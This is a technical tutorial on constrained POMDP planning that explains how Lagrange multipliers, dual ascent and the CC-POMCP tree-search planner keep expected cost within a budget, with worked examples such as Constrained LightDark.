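# Lagrange multipliers in safety-constrained POMDP planning: how one global multiplier misguides tree search, and what local multipliers change

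## Planning under uncertainty with a limit on cost

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing the full state of the world. Researchers apply it to problems such as driving, aircraft collision avoidance and underground carbon dioxide storage, where sensors are noisy and actions have uncertain outcomes. In a constrained POMDP, or CPOMDP, actions can also incur a cost, such as damage or leakage, and the agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping expected cost within a limit. Planners for large problems usually convert that limit into a penalty per unit of cost, called the Lagrange multiplier. Using the same multiplier for every situation the agent might reach causes problems.

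### State, belief and policy

The world is in a state s, which the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives a reward R(s, a) and an observation o, which has probability Z(o | s′, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent chooses actions using only its history h, which is the sequence of its past actions and observations, and whatever it assumed about the state at the start.

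A history implies a belief b, which is a probability distribution over the states the world might now be in. Bayes' rule carries the belief forward one step at a time:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The belief update spreads the old belief over the states that the action could lead to, weights each state by how well it fits the observation, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. A rover stands before a cave tunnel that has rocks in it with probability 0.5, and its sensor reports the terrain correctly 80% of the time. One report of rocks raises the probability to 0.8. If rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels, the report raises the expected damage of entering from 5 to 8, even though the tunnel itself hasn't changed.

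An agent that cares only about reward needs to remember only its belief. In *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) call the belief a sufficient statistic for optimal decisions. Planning papers therefore use "history" and "belief" fairly interchangeably.

A policy π gives, for each history, the action to take, or the probabilities with which to choose among several. To compare policies, planners add up the rewards that each would bring on average and shrink the later ones: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below one. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps off counts for about 60%. The value of a policy from the initial belief b₀ is then

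V_R(b₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E averages over everything that chance decides, including the starting state, the transitions, the observations and any random choices in the policy itself. In an ordinary POMDP the task is to find the policy with the highest V_R(b₀).

### Adding a budget

The constrained version attaches a cost C(s, a), never negative, to each step, and defines V_C(b₀) as the expected discounted sum of costs in just the same way. A budget ĉ caps it:

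maximise V_R(b₀) over policies π, subject to V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ

A problem may have several costs, each with its own budget. The cap applies at b₀, before the agent has done or seen anything.

Designers can also include the damage in the reward as a penalty and tune the penalty until the behaviour looks acceptable. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConstrainedZero* for keeping damage and reward separate, so that the designer can state the level of safety wanted instead of searching for a penalty that produces it.

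An ordinary POMDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a CPOMDP may not, because of its cost budget. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and there are only two plans: a cautious one with an expected cost of 0, and a bold one that earns more but has an expected cost of 0.2. The best policy chooses each plan with probability 0.5, which brings the expected cost to exactly 0.1. A deterministic policy must either take the cautious plan and earn less, or take the bold plan and exceed the budget.

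### A worked case: Constrained LightDark

The original Light Dark problem, as Sunberg and Kochenderfer set it up, is a benchmark small enough to follow by hand. An agent moves along a number line and has to reach the origin. Choosing the action 0 at the origin ends the task with a reward of 100, while choosing it anywhere else brings a penalty of 100. Every step also carries a penalty of 1. The agent's moves are reliable, but it doesn't know exactly where it is. At position s, its position reading has a standard deviation of |s − 10|, so readings are exact at 10, in the "light", and get worse farther away.

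The good strategy is to walk away from the goal, find one's position in the light, and then return to the goal. Over 1,000 simulations, the two planners that Sunberg and Kochenderfer designed to account for the value of information averaged 56 and 57 points. QMDP, which plans as if the state will become visible after one step and so assigns no value to gathering information, averaged about −6.

Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, tested their planners on a version with a cliff just beyond the light. The agent can move by 0, ±1, ±5 or ±10. Its initial belief is the normal distribution N(2, 2), the goal lies near 0, and the light is still at 10. Each step the agent spends above 12 incurs a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.1.

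A first move of +10 goes straight to the light, but it shifts the centre of the belief from 2 to 12, which is on the edge, so the agent ends up beyond it in half of all runs. That alone is close to half a unit of expected cost, nearly five times the budget. A first move of +5 puts the centre at 7, and the agent then crosses the edge only if it began more than 5 units above its best guess. If the second 2 in N(2, 2) is a standard deviation, the chance of that is about 0.6%; if it is a variance, the chance is far smaller. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, accordingly describe +5 as the largest safe step toward the light.

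The step also gives the agent better information. Under the noise rule of the original problem, moving from 2 to 7 cuts the standard deviation of a reading from 8 to 3. The step does not make the rest of the trip safe, because a second +5 taken regardless of the reading would bring the centre of the belief to 12, where +10 would have put it. Whether another large step is acceptable depends on the reading the agent gets at 7, so a planner has to work out a sensible continuation for each reading to value the first +5 correctly.

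### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a plan safe may mean that its expected cost is within budget, that few runs go over budget, or that no run does. A CPOMDP constrains only the expected cost.

The violation rate is the share of individual runs whose cost exceeds the budget. One plan can have a higher violation rate than another but a lower expected cost. In Constrained LightDark, if we ignore the discounting of the first few steps, a plan that goes above 12 for a single step in 10% of runs, and never otherwise, has an expected cost of 0.1. This meets the budget with a violation rate of 10%. A plan that goes above 12 in only 1% of runs, but then stays there, accumulates a cost of about 20 in each of those runs with γ = 0.95. Its expected cost is therefore about 0.2, which is twice the budget, even though its violation rate is 1%.

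Limiting expected cost also partly limits how often very costly runs occur. Since costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that, with a budget of ĉ, at most a fraction ĉ/x of runs can cost x or more. This is useful for runs that cost at least ten times the budget, where the bound is 10%, but not for runs that only just exceed it, where the bound is nearly 100%. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) similarly criticizes constrained models in which the agent sees the state, because they can limit expected costs but cannot guarantee a limit on the probability of a violation.

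The chance-constrained POMDP, which Moss and colleagues use, directly limits how often runs fail by requiring the probability of ever entering a specified failure set to stay below a threshold Δ. They point out that aviation and finance often set their safety requirements in this form. A CPOMDP constrains average cost instead, so a policy that solves one problem may not solve the other.

Requiring every run to stay within budget is stricter still, and can be impossible to satisfy under state uncertainty. If the agent's starting position in Constrained LightDark literally follows N(2, 2), which has no upper bound, there is a minute chance that the agent starts above 12 and incurs a cost immediately, so no policy could meet the requirement. Ho and colleagues make the milder point that worst-case limits may be too conservative for POMDPs, where some uncertainty about the state always remains.

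The field's terminology can mislead. The "inviolable hard constraint value budgets" of Jamgochian and colleagues limit a policy's average cost, but a newcomer could easily take the phrase to mean that no run ever exceeds the budget. Stocco and colleagues report the violation rate next to the mean cost, which is good practice, but their planners do not optimise the violation rate.

### Searching a tree of histories

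An offline solver computes a complete policy before the agent acts, while an online planner chooses only the next action. The online planner searches futures the agent could reach from its current belief, and replans after each real observation. Most of the constrained planners build on POMCP (partially observable Monte-Carlo planning), an online method that Silver and Veness (2010) introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) still describes POMCP as widely adopted.

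POMCP addresses two obstacles to planning. First, a belief over n states is a list of n numbers, which is impractical when n is very large. Second, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With seven actions and two observations, there are more than half a million histories of five steps. POMCP samples states and histories instead of enumerating them, using a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

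The samples go into a search tree whose nodes are histories. The root is the agent's actual history so far, and each path downward adds an imagined action, then an imagined observation, and so on. Every node stores the number of times N(h) that the search has visited it and the average return V(h) of the simulations that passed through it. Writing ha for the history h followed by the action a, one simulation goes like this:

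1. Draw a state at random from the belief at the root. The simulator treats this state as the true one, while the choice of actions depends only on the history.
2. Move down the tree. At each history, choose the action with the highest estimated value plus an exploration bonus, and let the simulator supply the observation that leads to the next node.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it and play out the rest of the run with a simple default policy, such as random actions. This is the rollout.
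4. Go back up the path, adding one to each visit count and folding the discounted return into each average.

General accounts of Monte Carlo tree search divide it into slightly different stages. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026), for example, lists selection, expansion, simulation and backup, so adding a new leaf and running the rollout are separate stages.

The rule for choosing actions on the way down has the name UCB1, for upper confidence bound. It picks the action a that maximises

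V(ha) + c · √( log N(h) / N(ha) )

The square root is large for actions that the search has seldom tried and shrinks as their count N(ha) grows. The constant c sets the weight on exploration; with c = 0, the search always takes the action that looks best so far. Suppose the search has visited a node 100 times, trying one action 90 times for an average of 10 and a second action 10 times for an average of 8. With c = 5, the bonuses are about 1.1 and 3.4. The totals are then 11.1 and 11.4, so the search tries the second action next.

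When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. After it receives a real observation, the matching node becomes the new root, and the planner discards the other branches. Each node also stores the states in which simulations reached it, and those stored at the new root are samples that approximate the new belief. Silver and Veness proved that with a correct belief, a finite horizon and a suitable c, the estimated values converge to the optimal ones. They ran the method on a partially observable version of PacMan with about 10⁵⁶ states.

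Convergence results describe the long run, but in practice a search has only seconds. V(ha) averages over every simulation that took action a at h, including those that took poor actions later because the search was still exploring. A branch that is excellent when followed by good decisions can therefore have a mediocre estimate until the search has visited it often enough to find those decisions. The first +5 in Constrained LightDark is an example.

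That benchmark also requires changing the tree, because its observations are real numbers. Two simulations practically never produce the same reading, so each one starts a new branch and the tree never grows past its first layer. The standard fix, progressive widening, limits a node with N visits to about k·N^α children, for user-chosen constants k and α, and sends further simulations through existing branches. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's POMCPOW uses progressive widening and also weights the sampled states by how well they fit each observation, which keeps the beliefs inside the tree from collapsing to a single state.

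None of this accounts for cost. A search can easily record each action's average cost Q_C(h, a) beside its average reward, but how to use that cost is less obvious. Offline solvers handle budgets, but they are impractical for large problems because they have to find a policy for the whole problem in advance. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (2018), Lee, Kim and colleagues gave a leading offline solver ten minutes on a simulated Mars rover task, and it already failed to find a policy within budget at 12,544 states. Pruning every action whose estimated cost exceeds ĉ also fails. Early estimates come from crude rollouts, so the search rejects good actions on poor evidence, and once it has rejected every action, it can only choose at random. On the smallest version of the rover task, a planner that pruned this way had an average cost of 12.74 against a budget of 1. Lee and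 colleagues instead proposed CC-POMCP, which keeps every action in the tree and uses a multiplier to weigh its cost against its reward.

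## Turning the cost limit into a price

At a multiplier of λ, the agent gives up λ points of reward for each unit of expected cost. The Lagrangian puts this price and the budget into one score,

L(π, λ) = V_R(b₀) − λ · ( V_C(b₀) − ĉ )

where λ is at least zero and both values depend on the policy π. A policy that goes over budget by half a unit loses λ/2 points, and one that stays half a unit under gains λ/2. Jamgochian and colleagues write the planning problem in this form:

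max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

This is still the original problem, as we can see by imagining an opponent who looks at the policy and then picks λ to minimize the score. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can drive the score to minus infinity by raising λ without limit. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves a score of V_R(b₀). The agent therefore chooses the policy with the highest reward among those within budget.

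So far the problem is no easier, because the opponent moves second. Lagrangian relaxation reverses the order, fixing λ first and letting the agent respond. The term λĉ is then a constant, and the agent only has to maximise V_R(b₀) − λV_C(b₀). This is an ordinary POMDP in which each step pays R(s, a) − λC(s, a), so a planner can use any method for ordinary POMDPs. If V*_λ(b₀) is the optimal value of that POMDP, the agent's best score at price λ is

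d(λ) = V*_λ(b₀) + λĉ

which is called the dual function. It is never lower than the best reward available within the budget. A policy within budget has V_C(b₀) − ĉ ≤ 0, so its score L is at least its reward, and d(λ) is the highest score of any policy. Every price therefore gives an upper bound on what the agent can achieve, and the dual problem is to find the price that gives the lowest bound. The planner has to search for this price, since, as Walraven and Spaan (2018) point out in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, there is often no way to know in advance which weights will keep cost within its limit while maximising reward.

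### Two plans and a budget of 1

Suppose the agent has only two plans and a cost budget of 1. The safe plan has reward 0 and cost 0, and the risky plan has expected reward 10 and expected cost 2. The safe plan's score is 0 − λ(0 − 1) = λ, and the risky plan's score is 10 − λ(2 − 1) = 10 − λ. The dual function at each λ is the larger of these two scores.

| Price λ | Score of safe plan | Score of risky plan | d(λ) | Cost of best plan minus budget |
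|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | +1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | +1 or −1 (tie) |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | −1 |

The lowest value of d(λ) is 5, at λ = 5, so no policy within budget can have an expected reward above 5. Neither plan alone reaches this bound within the budget, but choosing each with probability 1/2 does, with an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 5. The duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the best achievable reward, is therefore zero. If the agent could not randomise, it would have to take the safe plan for a reward of 0, and the gap would be 5.

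The price of 5 is also the reward the agent gains per extra unit of budget. With a budget of 1.1 instead of 1, it could take the risky plan 55% of the time and earn 5.5, which is half a point more. This rate holds until the budget reaches 2. Beyond that, the agent can always take the risky plan, so more budget adds nothing and the optimal price is zero.

No price makes the half-and-half mixture the only best choice. At 4.9 the agent strictly prefers the risky plan, and at 5.1 the safe one. At exactly 5 it is indifferent between the two plans and every mixture of them, including those that exceed the budget.

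### The linear program behind the price

An agent in a CPOMDP chooses an action at each belief it reaches, and its expected reward is not linear in the probabilities of those choices. For instance, if a reward requires two specific actions in a row and the agent takes each with probability p, it gets the reward with probability p². *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) describes the standard way around this for constrained Markov decision processes, which are the same kind of problem with a visible state. The method optimises how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there, instead of the action probabilities.

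For a CPOMDP, the belief plays the part of the state. The discounted occupancy y(b, a) is the expected number of times that the agent holds belief b and takes action a, with an occurrence at step t counting as γᵗ:

y(b, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(bₜ = b, aₜ = a)

Over an infinite horizon these numbers add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95. Total reward and total cost are both linear in y, so Lee and colleagues can write the whole problem as a linear program:

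maximise Σ R(b, a) y(b, a), summed over all b and a, subject to

- Σₐ y(b′, a) = 1[b′ = b₀] + γ Σ T(b′ | b, a) y(b, a), for every belief b′
- Σ C(b, a) y(b, a) ≤ ĉ
- y(b, a) ≥ 0

Here R(b, a) and C(b, a) are averages over the states possible under b, T(b′ | b, a) is the probability that the next belief is b′, and 1[b′ = b₀] equals one at the initial belief and zero elsewhere. The first line requires the agent to act at each belief exactly as often as it arrives there. The second line is the cost limit. The policy recovered from a solution chooses action a at belief b with probability y(b, a) / Σₐ′ y(b, a′).

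In the two-plan example, treating each plan as a single action gives one belief and two variables that sum to one. The program maximises 10·y(risky) subject to 2·y(risky) ≤ 1, so y(risky) = 1/2.

Every linear program has a dual, which is a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. The bookkeeping constraint for belief b gives a variable V(b), and the budget gives the variable λ. The dual of the program above is

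minimise V(b₀) + λĉ, subject to

- V(b) ≥ R(b, a) − λC(b, a) + γ Σ T(b′ | b, a) V(b′), for every belief b and action a
- λ ≥ 0

The first line is a Bellman inequality, which requires the value of a belief to be at least what the agent would get by taking any action a there and then collecting the value of the next belief. For a fixed λ, the smallest V that satisfies these inequalities is the optimal value function of the POMDP with reward R − λC. The dual program therefore minimises V*_λ(b₀) + λĉ, which is the dual function from before.

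Solving either program exactly is usually infeasible because the agent may be able to reach infinitely many beliefs. Walraven and Spaan use a different linear program, in which each variable is the probability of following one complete policy. Their method adds policies a few at a time, finding each by solving an unconstrained POMDP. Solving the linear program then gives the probabilities for mixing these policies within the budget.

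### Why the gap is zero, and how much chance is needed

When the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, linear programming theory shows that both programs have the same optimal value, provided some policy meets the budget. This property, called strong duality, is harder to prove when the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, prove it for discounted problems with finitely many actions, countably many possible observations and bounded costs. Their result is for teams of agents, with the single-agent problem as a special case.

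The proof starts from the fact that these assumptions allow only countably many histories. This makes the set of policies compact, which roughly means that a sequence of ever better policies has a limit that is also a policy. Each agent then picks a whole policy at random at the start and follows it. The Lagrangian is well behaved in these mixtures and linear in λ, so a minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped. The last step is to show that an agent can reproduce any such mixture by randomising its individual actions as it goes. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses a similar argument when the state is visible.

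The theorem does not cover Constrained LightDark, whose real-valued position readings are uncountable. This may not matter much in practice, since a real sensor reports a finite number of digits.

Strong duality is a little surprising here, because the problem is not convex in the policy's action probabilities, and non-convex problems often have a duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves strong duality for reinforcement learning and shows that it holds approximately when a sufficiently flexible parametric model represents the policy.

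The linear program also bounds how much randomness an optimal policy needs. If a linear program with nonnegative variables has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints. Suppose the policy can reach N beliefs and the problem has K separate budgets, which makes N + K constraints. Each belief needs at least one positive y(b, a), because the agent has to do something there. At most K other variables can then be positive, and each adds an extra action with positive probability at some belief. With one budget, the agent therefore needs to randomize between two actions at no more than one belief. By the same counting, Walraven and Spaan's program has an optimal solution that mixes at most K + 1 whole policies.

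### Finding the price

For a fixed policy π, L(π, λ) is a straight line in λ. Its height at λ = 0 is the policy's reward, and its slope is ĉ − V_C(b₀), so the line slopes down if the policy is over budget and up if it is under. At each λ, the dual function takes the value of the highest line. The maximum of a set of straight lines is convex, so any local minimum of the dual function is also a global minimum.

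Lee and colleagues prove that the dual function is piecewise linear and convex. In the simplest case, with a finite horizon and finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many deterministic policies. One of them is always optimal for a fixed λ, so the graph consists of finitely many straight pieces and bends where the optimal policy changes. An infinite horizon can have infinitely many policies and therefore infinitely many bends, but the function remains convex, and the search for λ requires only convexity.

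Let π_λ be an optimal policy at the current price λ. If the price changes to λ′, the agent could still follow π_λ, so its best score at λ′ is at least the score of π_λ there:

d(λ′) ≥ d(λ) + ( ĉ − V_C(b₀) ) · (λ′ − λ)

where V_C(b₀) is the cost of π_λ. If π_λ is over budget, the right-hand side is larger than d(λ) for every λ′ below λ, so lowering the price can only make the bound worse. If π_λ is under budget, the same is true of raising it. The quantity V_C(b₀) − ĉ therefore gives the right direction in which to move, and if it is zero then λ is already optimal. At a bend in the graph several policies tie and there is no single slope, but the inequality holds for each of them. The term for such a slope is a subgradient. The update is

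λ ← λ + αₙ · ( V_C(b₀) − ĉ )

with αₙ as the step size at the n-th update, and the planner resets λ to zero if it goes negative. CC-POMCP uses the same rule with sampled estimates of cost. The planner does not have to work out how the policy would change with λ. It solves the POMDP at the current price and measures the cost of the solution.

The planning papers call this rule dual ascent, even though it moves down the dual function. The name fits problems stated as minimisation, as in Khan and Subramanian's paper, where the signs are reversed and the rule moves up the dual function.

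With a fixed step size, the price λ may never settle. In the two-plan example, with αₙ = 1 and a starting price of 4.5, the agent picks the risky plan, goes over budget by 1, and raises the price to 5.5. It then picks the safe plan, comes in under budget by 1, and lowers the price to 4.5, and the cycle repeats. The usual conditions for convergence are that the step sizes sum to infinity, so that λ can move as far as it needs to, and that their squares have a finite sum, so that the steps shrink fast enough to average out noise in the cost estimates. The sequence αₙ = 1/n satisfies both.

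These conditions do not ensure quick convergence. In the example, if λ starts at 0 and αₙ = 1/n, λ first passes 5 after 83 updates. With αₙ = 4/n, which also satisfies the conditions, the first three updates set λ to 4, 6 and about 4.67.

A planner can avoid some wasted search if it knows how large λ might need to be. Suppose some policy has an expected cost of at most ĉ − τ, for a positive amount of slack τ. The existence of such a policy is called Slater's condition. At the optimal price λ*, that policy's score is at least its own reward plus λ*τ. The score cannot exceed d(λ*), which by strong duality is the optimal reward, so

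λ* ≤ (optimal reward − reward of the policy with slack) / τ

In the two-plan example, the safe plan has slack 1 and reward 0, so the upper bound on λ* is 5, which is also its exact value. Planners usually don't know the optimal reward beforehand, so Lee and colleagues use the range of possible rewards per step, R_min to R_max, and cap λ at (R_max − R_min) / (τ(1 − γ)).

This upper limit can be very loose. In Constrained LightDark, a single step can earn or lose about 100, and the budget is 0.1. Even if some policy has almost no expected cost, so that τ is close to 0.1, the formula with γ = 0.95 allows prices up to about 40,000. If no policy has slack, the price may have no upper limit. In the two-plan example with a budget of 0, every price of 5 or more is optimal.

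### One price for every belief

The dual program has a separate value V(b) for each belief but only one λ, which appears in every belief's Bellman inequality. There is one multiplier because there is one cost limit, which applies to the total expected cost from b₀. At the optimum, an agent that has just started and an agent that has already taken twenty actions and received alarming readings should therefore apply the same penalty λ to each unit of cost.

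Linear programming also implies that an optimal policy actually follows this price. If an optimal solution has y(b, a) > 0, the inequality for b and a must hold with equality at λ*. Every action that an optimal policy takes at a belief it can reach therefore maximises

R(b, a) − λ*C(b, a) + γ Σ T(b′ | b, a) V(b′)

with the same λ* throughout.

If the price differed between histories, the agent could collect more reward at the same expected cost. Suppose that one more unit of expected cost after one history would add 8 points of reward, while a unit already used after another history adds only 3. Moving that unit from the second history to the first would leave expected cost from b₀ unchanged and raise expected reward by 5. An optimal policy leaves no such trade available, so one price fits every history. The units here are discounted and weighted by the probability of reaching each history.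 Reward and cost must also be discounted at the same rate, as they are in a CPOMDP with a single γ, or the price would have to change over time.

A single price can lead the agent to take a risk after one observation and decline it after another. Suppose the agent first receives one of two equally likely observations. A risky action earns 10 in either case, but its cost is 1 after the first observation and 4 after the second. Declining the risk gives zero reward and zero cost. With a budget of 0.5, the agent should take the risk only after the first observation, for an expected reward of 5. A price of 5 produces this behaviour, because the scalarised value of the risk is 10 − 5 = 5 after the first observation and 10 − 20 = −10 after the second. Any price strictly between 2.5 and 10 would work too.

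*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) proves a closely related result for long-run average reward, in a model where the agent sees the state. Its first theorem gives four conditions under which a policy is optimal from a starting state x. The policy must satisfy the constraint, the multiplier must not be negative, and the multiplier times the unused part of the constraint must be zero. With probability one, the policy must also choose an action that solves Bellman's equation at each state it visits, where the reward includes the constraint term weighted by the multiplier.

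Their second theorem is that, if these conditions hold from x, the same multiplier and value function satisfy Bellman's equation at every state the policy can reach from x. This follows because the agent has a positive chance of arriving at any reachable state, so if the equation failed at one, the condition along the path would fail with positive probability.

These theorems do not directly cover discounted CPOMDPs, for which the support comes from the dual program. They also assume that a suitable multiplier exists, whereas Khan and Subramanian prove existence under Slater's condition. But the theorems show that a common multiplier does not depend on discounting. Chong and colleagues add that a policy that satisfies Bellman's equation at a later state may still violate the original limit if that limit is applied afresh from that state, a difficulty they trace to an example by Haviv.

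### What the agent still has to get right

An agent that knows λ* exactly may still follow a bad policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that every optimal policy of a constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but that other policies may maximise it too. In their example, an agent moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and it wants to spend as much time as possible in the third. The optimal multiplier for each requirement is 1, which makes time in every place worth the same. Every policy then maximises the Lagrangian, including one that stays in one place, so the multipliers give the agent no way to choose between policies.

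To break a tie, the agent needs the cost limit ĉ as well as the multiplier. Lee and colleagues choose the probabilities of the tied actions so that expected cost equals ĉ whenever λ* is positive. In the two-plan example, this means solving 2p = 1, where p is the probability of taking the risky plan. Ties at several histories require coordination, because a calculation at one history alone doesn't reveal whether the choice at another already uses up the cost limit. Suppose the agent sees a meaningless signal, heads or tails with equal probability, before it chooses between the same two plans. At λ = 5 it is indifferent after either signal. If it takes the risky plan after either signal, its expected cost is 2, which exceeds the limit of 1. If it takes the safe plan after either signal, it earns nothing. Taking the risky plan after heads and the safe plan after tails is optimal, because the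 signal then selects the risky plan with the required probability of 1/2.

Averaging over the course of the search is another way to find the right mixture. As the multiplier cycles between 4.5 and 5.5, neither plan is correct on its own, but the agent picks each half the time, which is the optimal mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the same effect in their three-place example. Over 1,000 rounds of ten steps, the policy kept switching between always staying in a required place and always leaving it, yet the average share of time spent there was one third. They prove that an agent that keeps updating its multipliers while it acts will meet its requirements in the long run, with a loss of reward proportional to the step size. This guarantee does not cover an agent that stops updating and keeps its latest policy.

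The problem is harder when the agent is not allowed to randomise. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025), which concerns reaching a goal under cost limits, searches for randomised policies and contrasts this with earlier methods that look for deterministic ones. After finding λ*, those earlier methods need a computationally intensive second stage that lists deterministic policies until it reaches the best one. λ* gives them an upper bound on reward, but the best deterministic policy may fall short of it, as the safe plan does by 5 points.

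The cost limit must also apply to an expected sum of step costs. A limit on the violation rate does not fit this form directly, because whether a step pushes a run over the limit depends on the cost the run has already accumulated, so one would have to add that running total to the state. The model must be known too. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap when the policy must perform well in the worst case over a range of possible models. The gap vanishes when the range shrinks to a single model.

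The last requirement, exact values, is the one that planners for large problems are least able to meet. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, calculate what one kind of approximation costs. Their agent remembers only its last l actions and the observations around them, which makes the problem finite, so strong duality holds for the approximate problem if it has slack. But a policy that meets the budget in the approximate problem may exceed it in the real one. With step rewards and costs between 0 and 1, they bound the error in either value by

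δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

where κ measures how quickly old information stops mattering to the belief. To be sure of meeting the real budget, one can lower the budget in the approximate problem by δ(l).

With γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.5, that reduction is about 0.78 for a memory of ten steps. If the real budget is 0.1, the memory must be at least 13 steps long for the reduction to be smaller than the budget. The bound is a worst case, and actual errors may be far smaller, but even much smaller errors can matter near λ*, where the best actions are often almost tied. In the two-plan example, overestimating the risky plan's reward by 0.1 at λ = 5 is enough to make an agent that takes the best-looking plan use twice its budget.

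## Tree search with one global multiplier

The update rule for λ requires the cost of an optimal policy at each value of λ, but solving a large POMDP exactly even once is infeasible. CC-POMCP, a planner by Lee and colleagues, uses estimates instead. It grows a single POMCP tree, takes the cost of the current best action from the tree's running averages, and adjusts λ slightly after every simulation.

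### One simulation, one change of price

An ordinary POMCP node keeps one average return for each action. CC-POMCP keeps two, Q_R(h, a) for reward and Q_C(h, a) for cost, along with the visit counts and the average immediate cost c̄(h, a). The search starts from a random λ and then repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. Draw a state from the belief at the root, h₀.
2. Move down the tree, choosing at each history the action with the highest Q_R(h, a) − λQ_C(h, a) + κ√( log N(h) / N(h, a) ). This is the UCB1 rule applied to the scalarised value, with κ as the exploration constant.
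3. On leaving the tree, add a node and run a rollout, which returns a total reward and a total cost.
4. Go back up the path, discounting both totals by γ at each step and folding them into the two averages.
5. At the root, find the action a that has the highest scalarised value without the exploration bonus, and set λ ← λ + αₙ(Q_C(h₀, a) − ĉ).
6. Clip λ to the range from 0 to (R_max − R_min) / (τ(1 − γ)), where τ is the slack of some policy that stays under budget.

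Because the tree stores the averages Q_R and Q_C separately, the planner can rescore actions for a new λ without running new simulations. Suppose one action has Q_R = 10 and Q_C = 2, and another has Q_R = 1 and Q_C = 0.1. At λ = 4 their scalarised values are 2 and 0.6, so the planner prefers the first action. At λ = 6 the values are −2 and 0.4, so it switches to the second. If the tree stored only the combined score, the planner would have to restart the search whenever λ changed.

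The fifth step uses the average cost of the action that currently looks best, not the cost of the latest simulation, so one high-cost simulation moves λ only slightly. The cost of trying a bad action at the root doesn't affect the update unless that action currently looks best. The costs of bad actions tried further down the tree can still affect it, because Q_C(h₀, a) averages over everything that happened after a.

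The multiplier λ also affects how much the search explores, because the exploration bonus is measured in points of reward and its coefficient κ stays fixed as λ changes. Suppose the search has tried an action ten times and one of those runs incurred a cost of 10, for an average cost of 1. With κ = 5 and 100 visits to the node, the bonus is about 3.4 points. At λ = 2, this more than offsets the 2-point penalty, and the search will soon try the action again. At λ = 50, the bonus would have to reach 50 points, which requires log N(h) = 1,000, so the search effectively won't try the action again while λ stays that high.

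Clipping prevents λ from growing without bound when early estimates are bad. A conference reviewer of the paper by Lee and colleagues worried that the cap was valid only for nonnegative rewards, but the published formula uses the range R_max − R_min, which removes that restriction. The user still has to supply τ, and few users will know how much slack the best cautious policy has. A cap that is too high is harmless in the long run, but a cap below the optimal λ can make the planner exceed its budget. In the two-plan example, where the optimal λ is 5, a planner with λ capped at 4 would take the risky plan every time and use twice the budget.

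### Choosing by chance between near-tied actions

When the search ends, the planner has to turn its estimates into an action. At the optimal price the best actions are often tied, and the right policy may be a mixture of them. Sampled values are practically never exactly equal, so CC-POMCP treats an action aᵢ as tied with the best action a* if their scalarised values differ by no more than

ν · [ √( log N(h, aᵢ) / N(h, aᵢ) ) + √( log N(h, a*) / N(h, a*) ) ]

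where ν is a constant that the user sets. The tolerance narrows as evidence accumulates. It is about 0.43ν when the search has tried both actions 100 times, and about 0.06ν after 10,000 tries each.

A small linear program then assigns a probability wᵢ to each tied action. With one cost it is

minimise λ(ξ⁺ + ξ⁻), subject to

- Σ wᵢ Q_C(h, aᵢ) = ĉ + ξ⁺ − ξ⁻
- Σ wᵢ = 1, and no variable is negative

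The variables ξ⁺ and ξ⁻ measure how far the mixture's expected cost lies above or below the budget ĉ, and the program brings that cost as close to ĉ as the tied actions allow. If two tied actions have costs on either side of the budget, the higher-cost action gets probability (ĉ − lower cost) / (higher cost − lower cost). In the two-plan example, this is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 1/2.

If all the tied actions have costs below the budget, the program picks the one with the highest cost. This makes sense because, when the multiplier is positive, a tied action with a higher cost must also have a higher reward.

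Errors in Q_C directly change the probabilities. If the search estimates the risky plan's cost at 1.6 when it is really 2, the planner draws that plan with probability 1/1.6, or 62.5%, and the true expected cost is 1.25. If the estimate is 2.5, the planner draws the plan only 40% of the time, and the true expected cost is 0.8.

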